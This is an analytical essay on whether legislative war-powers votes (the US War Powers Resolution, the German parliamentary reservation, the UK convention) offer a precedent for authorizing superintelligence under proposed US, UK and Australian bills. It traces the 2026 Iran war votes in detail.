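# War powers and parliamentary votes on military action as precedents for authorizing superintelligence

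## What is proposed for superintelligence, and why war votes are the comparison

Artificial superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. Several proposals would ban its development, and some of their supporters would keep the ban until the public agrees to lift it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, later copied the sentence into the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

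The sentence does not specify who would decide when either condition holds. Pollsters could measure buy-in, a government could hold a referendum, or a legislature could vote. A legislative vote has some advantages over the other two, because members debate in public and vote on the record, and the result can be law that binds developers. But a narrow majority on party lines would be weak evidence of "strong" buy-in, and no vote can produce a scientific consensus, though members can refuse to vote yes until they see one.

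Direct public votes have their own weakness, because voters may be answering a related but different question. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* counts roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centers in the November 2026 US elections, and about 33 restrictive measures passed. Utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure drove most of those votes, so the results are weak evidence of what the same voters think about superintelligence.

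An authorization vote is a legislative vote without which an act may not lawfully or properly go ahead. The closest precedent for such a vote on superintelligence is legislatures' record of voting on war, which is also dangerous and hard to reverse. Lawmakers have proposed AI bills that differ a good deal on who could lift a ban and how.

### The bills

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, treats a system as superintelligent on either of two grounds. The first is that it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is that it could plan and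 execute the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government. The House bill's performance test seems to be stricter. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a system has to surpass human cognitive abilities across most fields, so an AI that only equalled people would meet the summary's performance test but not this one.

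The ban is permanent. The sponsors describe no procedure for lifting it, so, as Landes points out, Congress would have to legislate again.

The same bill also contains a pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (the arithmetic steps that go into training), a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. The pause would end, without a second vote in Congress, once the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Congress would therefore vote only on the whole arrangement, and officials would decide the individual cases. Presumably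 those officials would also judge whether a system was merely advanced and eligible for approval, or superintelligent and banned, and that judgment could matter more than any later vote.

Both versions were still in committee after the November elections, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, but the elections have since changed the outlook. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, though it adds that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. The sponsors would also have to reintroduce the bill.

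In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. The American sponsors define superintelligence mainly by how a system compares with people, but the British definition does not mention human-level performance. Under the bill, a system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its capacity to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

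Under the draft, anyone who works to develop such a system, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk, commits a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Deploying or operating one is also an offence. The prohibition binds the Crown, which in UK law includes ministers and the armed forces. The draft has no clause for lifting the prohibition, so only a later Act of Parliament could do so.

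Parliament would still hold some smaller votes. The draft restricts work on "precursor skills", such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks independently, and "precursor accelerants", such as automated AI research. Both Houses would have to approve any addition the Home Secretary wanted to make to either list, and the removal of a computing provider from the official register of monitored firms. Most of these votes, then, apply to steps that tighten the regime. The precautions that developers must take in training would be easier to change, since a minister could amend them by regulations that stand unless one of the Houses objects.

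Sobel brought the bill in under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for legislation they want. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, according to Stan (2026) in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. The government had already declined to support it and was instead exploring narrower measures against national security risks, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

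The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principle, for 13 November 2026. No report of a debate or vote that day has come to light. According to an earlier legal note on Mondaq, the bill was unlikely to get much further without government backing. Such bills rarely become law anyway, because the Commons gives them little time. Burnham has since moved some way towards the sponsors' concerns, but has not adopted their proposed ban on building superintelligence. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a release of 1 December, he calls for international agreement on four "guardrails" covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and use for the public good.

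The data center moratorium, S. 4214, is the bill that comes closest to an explicit authorization vote, and it does not define superintelligence. Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its object is a building. An "artificial intelligence data center" is a site under common ownership or control that meets one of two tests:

- its operators use it to develop or run AI models at scale; or
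- it draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive 20 kilowatts or more.

Nobody could build or upgrade such a site until Congress had passed one or more laws that provided for federal review of AI products before release, spread the economic gains to workers, and protected electricity customers, the climate and local communities. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so that nobody could argue Congress had lifted it by implication, for example by funding a new safety office. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the whole Act without meeting any of these conditions.

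An Australian bill would work the same way. The independent MP Andrew Gee introduced it on 7 September 2026, and it would impose a moratorium on new AI data centres until Parliament had set up safeguards and expressly ended the restriction, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check*. The House of Representatives had not scheduled further debate when that article appeared.

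### Why war

Decisions to go to war resemble a decision to build superintelligence in four ways that bear on who should make them.

Just as a president or a cabinet can commit a country to a war, the heads of a handful of companies now decide how far and how fast to push AI. The sponsors' most frequent complaint is that so few people decide. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said the bill aims to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. The findings of the U.S. Senate moratorium bill include a line from an open letter of March 2023 that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Burnham says that "elected governments" must shape AI's future. That answers the complaint about companies, but it leaves open the central question of war powers, which is whether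 ministers may decide alone or need a vote in Parliament.

The stakes are also national or larger. The same findings cite Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. People who put the chance far lower may still accept that the risk would fall on everyone, including those who had no say. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by Pinsent Masons, reports that Sobel used nearly military language in the Commons, calling superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command".

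Secrecy could limit what legislators know in both cases. Governments that want to fight often hold intelligence that they will not show to the legislators whose votes they need. AI companies have trade secrets and security concerns, and ControlAI's draft ban also allows for secrecy. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee would receive the full emergency plans, while Parliament as a whole would see a summary. Ministers could publish only high-level conclusions from tests of AI systems, to keep anyone from working out the test methods. Members voting on whether to lift the ban might therefore have to rely on evidence that most of them had not seen.

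Finally, both acts are hard to undo. A government can bring troops home, but it cannot reverse the deaths or easily restore the order that the war destroyed. Whether an AI system can be withdrawn depends on timing. The draft UK bill would have courts order the destruction of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) after a conviction, which would work only if the authorities could still find and control every copy. The same draft would oblige ministers to plan for keeping the government running after someone deploys a superintelligence, evidently on the expectation that it could not be recalled.

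The comparison with war votes is an inference from these resemblances. The sponsors themselves draw comparisons with nuclear weapons. Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that governments could do the same now, and his summary with Casar likens the prison terms in their bill to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Arms control is a good guide to what governments might promise each other, but it is less useful on who within a country can authorize superintelligence, and on what happens when the executive (the president or government) doesn't want to seek approval. Legislatures have fought over those questions in war for decades. The parallel with war votes is loose in at least one respect, because war powers restrain the executive, whereas a ban on superintelligence would mostly restrain private companies.

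### Three systems and two kinds of rule

The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom each expect the legislature to have a say before or during military action, but each bases that expectation on a different kind of authority.

| Country | Source of the rule | Trigger | Default if the legislature does nothing | Enforcer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | War Powers Resolution, a statute of 1973 | Sending forces into "hostilities", or where hostilities are imminent | Fighting may go on for 60 days, with up to 30 more for withdrawal, and must then stop | Congress itself; courts have mostly declined to rule |
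| Germany | Parliamentary reservation, which the Federal Constitutional Court derived from the constitution in 1994 | Deploying armed forces abroad where they are likely to take part in armed operations | The deployment is forbidden | Federal Constitutional Court |
| United Kingdom | Convention, a political practice that grew from the Iraq vote of 2003 | Committing forces to combat abroad, with no agreed definition | The government may lawfully act, but MPs expect a debate first | House of Commons, by political pressure; no court |

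The trigger is the legal description of the act that requires a vote. The default is what happens if the legislature does nothing. Under prior approval, the act is forbidden until the legislature votes for it, while under disapproval, the act continues until the legislature votes to stop it. Sobel's bill uses both rules. Additions to the list of precursor skills need approval from both Houses, while changes to the training precautions stand unless either House votes them down.

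Germany requires parliament's approval before military action, and a court can enforce this. In the United Kingdom, ministers can legally act without a vote, and custom is the only reason for them to wait for one. The American statute lets the president begin military action but, on paper, prohibits continuing it after 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents have disputed that limit, and when they ignore it, the action in practice continues unless Congress votes to stop it.

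Suppose a president wants to act and only 34 of the 100 senators support him. If he needs prior approval from Congress, he loses, because a majority in either chamber can withhold its consent. Under a disapproval rule, Congress must pass a law to stop him, and he can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so his 34 senators are enough to let him continue.

A ban on superintelligence that only a new law can lift is a form of prior approval. Once such a ban is law, inaction favors its supporters. No such ban exists now, so developers may go ahead until a legislature stops them. In the United States, that would take a law, and President Trump has resisted greater federal oversight of AI. If he vetoed a ban and every member voted, its supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him. By Lau and colleagues' count, a united Democratic party would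 still be 11 votes short in the Senate and about 30 short in the House.

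## The view that a statute alone does not bind: the US War Powers Resolution

For four decades, opponents of American wars have needed two-thirds of both houses of Congress to override a president's veto, and presidents of both parties have kept fighting past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. Critics conclude that a statute can do little on its own, because the president decides whether the law applies to what he is doing and judges decline to correct him.

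Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, and Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, make this case in Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026). They want Congress to keep the statute but define its terms, shorten its deadline and cut off money automatically once the deadline passes.

### What the statute requires

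Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in November 1973 over President Nixon's veto. Lyndon Johnson had expanded the war in Vietnam under a broadly worded resolution of 1964, and many members wanted to take back the decision to go to war, which they felt Congress had given away.

The War Powers Resolution requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. The president judges when consultation is possible, and presidents have often only briefed a few congressional leaders shortly before an operation.

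If he acts without a declaration of war, he must send Congress a written report within 48 hours. Three situations call for one:

- he sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent;
- he sends forces equipped for combat into a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters;
- he substantially enlarges a combat-equipped force that is already in a foreign country.

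The 60-day clock starts only when the president has to report actual or imminent hostilities. If he files late or not at all, it runs from the day the report was due, so on paper he gains no time by not reporting. When the clock runs out, he must end the military action unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the fighting, extended the deadline, or cannot meet because of an attack on the United States. He may take up to 30 more days if he certifies that he needs them to withdraw the troops safely.

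Section 5(c) also gave Congress a way to end the fighting sooner. The president had to remove the forces whenever both chambers told him to by concurrent resolution, which does not go to him for signature or veto. Section 8 bars anyone from inferring consent to a war from a spending law unless that law specifically authorizes the use of force and states that it does so for the purposes of the War Powers Resolution. Johnson's officials had cited the Vietnam appropriations as evidence that Congress agreed with them.

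The drafters left "hostilities" undefined, although the word triggers the deadline. The House Foreign Affairs Committee explained in its report on the bill that it preferred the word to "armed conflict" because it was broader, covering confrontations in which nobody had yet fired but there was a clear danger of fighting. Two years later the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a much narrower working definition that required US units to be actively exchanging fire with hostile ones. Finucane and Bridgeman think the committee's reading deserves more weight, since the narrower one came from an executive branch that had tried to block the law with a veto. They concede that Congress would have been in a much stronger position if it had defined the word in the text.

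The narrower reading has mostly prevailed in practice, because the president applies the word first and usually nobody overrules him. An authorization rule for superintelligence would also depend on a definition, and the developers or officials restricted by the rule would be the first to interpret that definition.

### How Congress lost the concurrent resolution

In the early 1970s Jagdish Chadha overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials later suspended his deportation. The House overruled them with a resolution of its own, as the immigration statute allowed. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Two weeks later it affirmed a ruling against a veto by both chambers, which is closer to the veto in section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution.

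No court has ruled on section 5(c) itself. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, notes that some scholars think *Chadha* may not apply to it, though the conventional view is that it does. Later in 1983, Congress partly filled the gap by creating a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which go to the president and have the force of law if enacted. The procedure avoids the filibuster, which otherwise lets a minority of senators block a measure unless 60 vote to proceed.

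Only the Senate has a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which can become law. In the House, only concurrent resolutions get one, so members who want to force a vote over the Speaker's objections have to use a measure that probably isn't binding. A war's opponents can therefore win votes in both chambers, on two different texts, without passing a law.

Finucane and Bridgeman call this "a complete inversion" of the Constitution, because a president once needed a majority of Congress to start a war, and now his opponents need two-thirds of each chamber to end one that he started alone. But *Chadha* cannot explain the whole record, since for nearly ten years before the decision Congress had an apparently valid power to end a conflict by concurrent resolution and never used it.

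### How presidents have avoided the deadline

The simplest method is careful wording. Presidents usually describe their reports as "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution rather than "pursuant to" it, which would imply that they were obeying it, and they seldom specify which of the three reporting situations applies. Their lawyers can then argue that no report has started the clock. For decades the only report to cite the hostilities provision was Gerald Ford's in 1975, on the rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and he sent it after the fighting had ended.

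Congress can itself declare by law that the clock has started, as it did in 1983 for US Marines in Lebanon. The same law authorized them to stay for 18 months. Ronald Reagan signed it but stated that he was giving up none of his constitutional authority. Lebanon is probably the best example of the War Powers Resolution working as its drafters hoped, because the deadline gave Congress and the president a reason to bargain over terms.

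During the Tanker War of 1987–88, when US and Iranian forces clashed repeatedly in the Persian Gulf, Reagan's administration treated each clash as a separate event. It sometimes told Congress that it considered the matter closed, then claimed a new 60 days when fighting resumed. Finucane calls this "salami-slicing". Members of the House sued to make Reagan file a report that would start the 60-day clock, but a federal judge dismissed the case. Government lawyers later argued at the International Court of Justice that Iran's attacks formed a recurring pattern, which supported a claim of self-defense but was hard to reconcile with what the administration had told Congress. Barack Obama's administration filed near-weekly reports on its strikes against the Islamic State in August and September 2014, before deciding that the 2001 authorization for use of military force (AUMF), passed after the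 September 11 attacks, covered them. Joe Biden's administration did much the same with strikes on Iran-backed militias from October 2023.

Bill Clinton's air war over Kosovo in 1999 lasted 78 days. On 28 April the House voted against declaring war and against ordering a withdrawal, and a resolution supporting the air campaign failed on a 213 to 213 tie. Weeks later Congress approved emergency money for the operation. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on what the law allows, concluded in 2000 that Congress had authorized the war to continue by paying for it. Section 8 of the War Powers Resolution seems to rule out that inference, but the office argued that one Congress cannot dictate how a later one expresses its consent.

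Sanders's data center bill has a clause requiring that the moratorium be ended expressly, which serves the same purpose as section 8. Judging by Kosovo, government lawyers could get around that clause if a later Congress funded something the moratorium forbade.

Tom Campbell, a California Republican, and other House members sued Clinton over Kosovo. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), a federal appeals court held that they lacked standing, meaning a personal injury that a court can remedy, because they had lost votes in the House and still had legislative means of stopping the president, such as passing a law against the war or cutting off funds. Judge Laurence Silberman thought courts had no workable test for deciding when a war exists, but Judge David Tatel thought they did.

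Obama reported the bombing of Libya to Congress in March 2011 and was still bombing when the 60 days ran out in May. The Office of Legal Counsel believed that the operation amounted to hostilities. Obama preferred the opposite view, which Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended before the Senate. Koh relied on four factors in combination:

- the mission was limited, with US forces supporting a NATO operation under a UN mandate;
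- US forces faced little danger, because there were no ground troops and Libya could not effectively threaten the aircraft;
- the risk of escalation was low;
- the military means were limited, mostly to suppressing air defenses and to strikes by Predator drones.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by John Kerry, a Democrat like Obama, approved a text stating that these operations were hostilities, but Congress never enacted it. Two of Koh's factors depend on how safe Americans are, so on his reading a president with better drones has more freedom to bomb without a vote, however many people he kills. That is an odd result for a law about who decides on war, though it fits the statute's concern with putting American troops in danger.

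Congress twice passed a binding measure against military action in Donald Trump's first term. In 2019, a joint resolution to end US support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen passed the Senate by 54 to 46 and the House by 247 to 175. Trump vetoed it, arguing that US forces were not in hostilities there except against terrorist groups and that the measure weakened his constitutional powers. In 2020, after a US strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Congress passed a similar resolution on Iran, which he also vetoed. The Senate failed to override either veto.

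In September 2025 Trump's second administration began bombing boats that it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, and it reported the first strikes to Congress. As the 60 days ended in November, an official told reporters that the strikes weren't hostilities, because drones carried out most of them from ships too far away for anyone on the boats to hit back. This extended Koh's reasoning to operations in which the targets could not shoot at Americans at all. The strikes had not changed in kind since September, when, as Finucane and Bridgeman point out, the administration's report made sense only if it regarded them as hostilities, because it had not sent troops into any foreign country.

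### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and the opening attacks killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump had not asked Congress for authorization. He sent his report on 2 March, so the 60 days would end on 1 May, the deadline given in The Straits Times' *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades*. In Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), a discussion led by Anderson, Bridgeman argued that the date that mattered constitutionally was 28 February, when Trump should have sought authorization, and that the 60-day limit is only a backstop.

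Trump ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, but the US Navy kept up a blockade of Iranian ports. Shortly before the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the ceasefire had stopped the clock. Trump went further in a letter to Congress on 1 May, writing that the hostilities that began on 28 February had "terminated". PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) noted that he also made clear in the letter that the war might be far from over.

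Critics rejected the claim on both legal and factual grounds. A blockade is an act of war, as the Supreme Court held in the *Prize Cases* of 1863, which arose from Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports. Bridgeman and Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor, said the argument about a paused clock did "not pass the test of seriousness". On 19 April a US destroyer also fired on and disabled an Iranian-linked merchant ship, the *Toushka*, before Marines seized it. On 4 May US forces shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the next day that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. Trump told an audience in Florida on the day of the letter that "we're in a war".

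The administration's lawyers had recently argued nearly the opposite. In late April Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the war under international law as part of a conflict that had continued since at least June 2025. According to Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026), he reasoned that a ceasefire had stopped the fighting that month but had not formally ended the conflict. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because international law applies to "armed conflict" and the American statute to "hostilities". But the committee that drafted the statute chose "hostilities" as the wider term. On that reading, if the armed conflict continued through the 2025 ceasefire, hostilities should also have continued through the 2026 one.

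Democrats had been forcing votes since the war began. By mid-May seven joint resolutions had failed in the Senate and two concurrent resolutions in the House, mostly on party lines. On 19 May the Senate voted 50 to 47 to bring a joint resolution out of committee. On 3 June the House passed a concurrent resolution 215 to 208. It directed Trump to remove US forces from hostilities against Iran, apart from those needed to defend the United States or its allies from imminent attack. Anderson attributes the shift to the war's unpopularity, the missed deadline, and the primary defeats of sitting Republicans whose challengers Trump had backed, which left some of those Republicans with less to lose.

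The Senate adopted the House resolution on 23 June by 50 votes to 48. It was the first time both chambers had passed such a measure, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). Under the statute's 1973 terms, that would have obliged a president to withdraw. The White House told reporters that the vote had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026), and Trump ignored it.

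A day later Trump met Republican senators for lunch and criticized those who had voted for the resolution. The Senate then took up a separate measure to restrict his war powers, which could have become law, but it failed because key Republicans changed their votes. Four Republicans had supported a resolution that Trump could disregard, but there was no majority for a measure that he would have had to veto. Healy (2026), in *The Senate's failure to rein in Trump on Iran*, called the episode a reminder of how little practical power Congress keeps over war.

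The fighting resumed and grew over the summer. The House narrowly passed a second resolution in July while the Senate rejected a similar one, according to Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). The administration kept sending Congress notices, at times suggesting that hostilities had paused and restarted. In early September a reporter asked House Speaker Mike Johnson, whose chamber shares the constitutional power to declare war with the Senate, whether voters should judge him for the war's effect on their finances. He said he had "nothing to do with the prosecution of the war", according to Common Dreams' *We Are in a Constitutional Crisis* (2026).

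On 15 September the House passed another concurrent resolution, by 220 to 204, with seven Republicans in favor. Nine days later the Senate rejected a House-passed resolution by 49 to 50. On the same day NIAC Action, an Iranian-American advocacy group, sued Trump in federal court in Washington. According to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*, its lawyers asked for a declaration that the war was unconstitutional but did not at first ask the judge to halt it. To establish standing, they relied on injuries to members' relatives in Iran, such as bombing wounds and lost homes.

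The Republicans lost both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November. Vice President JD Vance wrote afterwards that "the reason we lost is the war". Sixteen days after the election, the outgoing Senate rejected the September House resolution by 48 to 51. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who had voted yes in September, switched to no. He said the measure did not go to the president and was "just a statement from Congress" that he had already made (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*). Breaking with Trump did little to protect House Republicans, as four of the five who had backed the resolution and stood for re-election lost their seats, according to *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump's authority to launch further Iran strikes* (Weiss, 2026).

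From January the new Democratic majorities should be able to pass concurrent resolutions at will, but they will be too small to break a filibuster or override a veto on their own. In *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026), Anderson therefore sees no direct route to ending the war. The Democratic senator Tim Kaine, who has led the war powers votes, drew a similar conclusion in Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. He said that Congress "can't make a president follow the law" if he intends to violate it, and that Democrats were looking at other means.

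### Replies to the critics

Defenders of presidential power explain this record differently. They say the statute does not bind because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, which left Congress no authority to impose it. Trump suggested as much on 1 May, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration was complying with parts of the law only to stay on good terms with Congress, according to Truthout's *Decades of Congressional Inaction Contributed to Illegal US-Israeli War on Iran*. The executive's lawyers have usually been more cautious. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress could set a 60-day limit, and in 1993 it thought the limit constitutional in most circumstances. Koh told Congress in 2011 that the Obama administration was not challenging the resolution's constitutionality, and Trump did not challenge it in his letter either.

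So presidents have mostly claimed to comply with the statute by reading it generously. In Libya and Iran, its practical effect was that Congress received an explanation while the bombing continued. Those explanations can still be taken as a point in the law's favor, because a president who thought it worthless would not have needed Koh's four factors or a letter about a ceasefire. The statute may have done more to keep other operations short, but presidents generally prefer to finish within 60 days anyway, so its influence is very hard to separate from their other reasons for wanting a quick end.

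Anderson gives the critics a more technical reply. He agrees that concurrent resolutions and vetoed joint resolutions lack the force of law, but he argues that they still have legal effects because of how the executive justifies using force. Its lawyers say that the president may act without Congress when important national interests are at stake and the operation's nature, scope and duration fall short of a "war" in the constitutional sense. They base much of this power on practice, arguing that presidents have long used force abroad, that Congress has known and put up with it, and that the practice has therefore become part of the president's constitutional authority. Each objection that Congress puts on the record weakens that argument.

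The same reasoning applies under the framework that courts use most often for such disputes, which Justice Robert Jackson set out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In that case the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's "expressed or implied will". A resolution that passes both chambers is good evidence of that will, even if it isn't law. Anderson adds that the executive can hardly dismiss such evidence, because its own lawyers cite non-binding resolutions when Congress has supported a president.

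Such votes could also make judges more willing to hear a case. Courts have mostly refused to decide war powers disputes, because the plaintiffs lack standing or because the judges think the elected branches should settle the matter. Several judges have indicated that they might rule if Congress and the president had reached a real impasse. In *Dellums v. Bush* (1990), members of Congress tried to stop George H. W. Bush from attacking Iraq without a vote. Judge Harold Greene rejected the government's claim that no court could rule on the question, but he found the case premature because a majority of Congress had not taken a position.

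When Anderson made this argument on 8 June, no such resolution had yet passed both chambers. One passed two weeks later, but it has not changed the fighting so far. The legal effects he describes depend on a court ruling, and none has come to light in the NIAC Action case. If the case does reach the merits, the judge will find a mixed record, because the Senate rejected similar resolutions in July, September and November. Government lawyers could cite those votes as a change of mind, although Tillis's explanation suggests that at least one senator's "no" in November did not reflect one. NIAC Action has also overstated its own position. Its *Congress Must Sue Trump to End Illegal Iran War* describes the June resolution as legislation that requires Trump to withdraw, but most lawyers since *Chadha* think a concurrent resolution cannot require that.

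Individual members of Congress almost certainly lack standing, but other plaintiffs might do better. At the Brookings session, Anderson, Bridgeman and Finucane thought that service members had the strongest case, and that Congress as an institution might have one. Anderson had suggested that the two chambers could authorize a lawsuit in the concurrent resolution itself, but they did not do so in June. A July proposal by Representative Gregory Meeks would require the House to sue, which becomes more realistic under a Democratic Speaker. The owner of a captured ship could in theory bring another *Prize Case* if the government asked a US court to confirm the seizure. The government has avoided doing so, and it returned the *Toushka*'s sailors to Iran through Pakistan in early May.

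The most substantial reply is that Congress can attach limits on military action to spending and defense bills the president wants. The coalition that failed to override Trump's Yemen veto later put limits on some US activities into annual defense bills, which he signed because he wanted their other provisions. One provision barred the Air Force from refueling Saudi coalition aircraft in flight, a modest limit because the Pentagon had already stopped doing so in late 2018. The American Conservative's *Congress Can End Trump's Unconstitutional War in Iran* cites a stronger precedent. In the summer of 1973, months before the War Powers Resolution existed, Congress barred spending on combat in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia after 15 August. Nixon had vetoed an earlier version with an immediate cutoff. He accepted the later date because he needed the spending bill that carried the ban, and the bombing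 of Cambodia stopped on schedule.

A funding limit works because a president who wants to fight has to ask Congress for money, so Congress can stop him without overriding a veto. Congress would have much less of this leverage over superintelligence, since private investors pay for most AI development. The wording of a ban can also leave gaps. In the 1980s Congress barred intelligence agencies from spending money to overthrow Nicaragua's government, and members of Reagan's National Security Council staff arranged support for the Contra rebels instead.

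Senate Democrats are trying to repeat the 1973 bargain before government funding expires on 11 December. Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kaine want a temporary spending bill to bar the use of funds for force against Iran until Congress authorizes it, while letting troops defend themselves, according to *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026). In return, they offer billions of dollars to replace munitions. Their proposal covers money the Pentagon already has and would end the blockade, according to Gulf News' *Democrats reluctant to risk US shutdown over Iran war funding*. Many Democrats do not want to risk a shutdown over the proposal. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, will not accept any limit that Trump opposes.

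Even a signed limit might not restrain the president much. The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action* quotes Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, as saying that the president's power to defend the country makes any restriction hard to enforce. In Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026), the Republican senator John Kennedy said that negotiators were about 90 percent of the way to a deal and that Democrats had given up on defunding the blockade. He called the remaining ban on offensive operations "a fiction" because the administration had classified everything it did against Iran as defensive. Washington also described its November strikes on Iran's Qeshm Island as defensive.

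## The view that a prior vote binds when a court enforces it: Germany

German soldiers may not take part in armed operations abroad until the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, has voted to send them. If a government goes ahead without a vote, any of the Bundestag's parliamentary groups can sue it in the Federal Constitutional Court, which decides for itself whether the operation needed a vote.

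American judges have mostly declined to decide such cases. In Germany, opposition parties can bring one even after losing a vote in the Bundestag. A simple majority of the Bundestag can also recall the troops, and the president cannot veto its decision.

Supporters of the German model can also answer the objection that votes are slow. Of the 96 requests that the Bundestag debated between March 2005 and May 2015, it settled 93 within two sitting weeks, according to the German Bundestag's *Final Report by the Commission* (2015). The commission, chaired by the former defence minister Volker Rühe, found that the government often took longer to draft a request than parliament took to decide it. If there is no time for a vote, the government may act first and seek approval afterwards.

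According to the same report, the Bundestag approved all 138 requests the government sent it from 1994 to May 2015. Sceptics quote this figure more than any other.

### How the judges found the rule

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, contains no clause requiring parliament's consent before troops go abroad. The question hardly came up until 1989. *Außer Kontrolle*, by the civil liberties association Humanistische Union, points out that every government until then had held that the Basic Law did not permit combat missions abroad.

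After reunification, Helmut Kohl's government took a different view. It sent ships to help monitor the arms embargo against Yugoslavia, let German crews fly in the NATO radar planes that watched the no-fly zone over Bosnia, and sent soldiers to the UN operation in Somalia. The opposition Social Democrats (SPD) sued over all three missions. The liberal FDP also sued over the flights, although it belonged to Kohl's coalition, according to the journal Blätter's *Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zum Einsatz der Bundeswehr* (1994).

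On 12 July 1994 the court gave Kohl's government most of what it wanted. It held that Article 24(2) of the Basic Law, which lets Germany join a system of mutual collective security, also permits the operations that usually come with membership, including UN missions with authority to use force. But it held that the government needs the Bundestag's "constitutive approval" for every armed deployment, generally in advance and by simple majority, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Press Release No. 29/1994* (1994). "Constitutive" means that the vote itself creates the legal permission, so a deployment without one is unlawful even if ministers think it necessary.

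The judges built this duty on three grounds, which Langenfeld, in *Mitwirkung des Bundestages bei Auslandseinsätzen der Bundeswehr*, lists.

The first was Article 59a, which had required a Bundestag decision before the armed forces went into action. Parliament deleted it in 1968, but the judges reasoned that parliament had done so for other reasons and had assumed that its own right to decide would continue.

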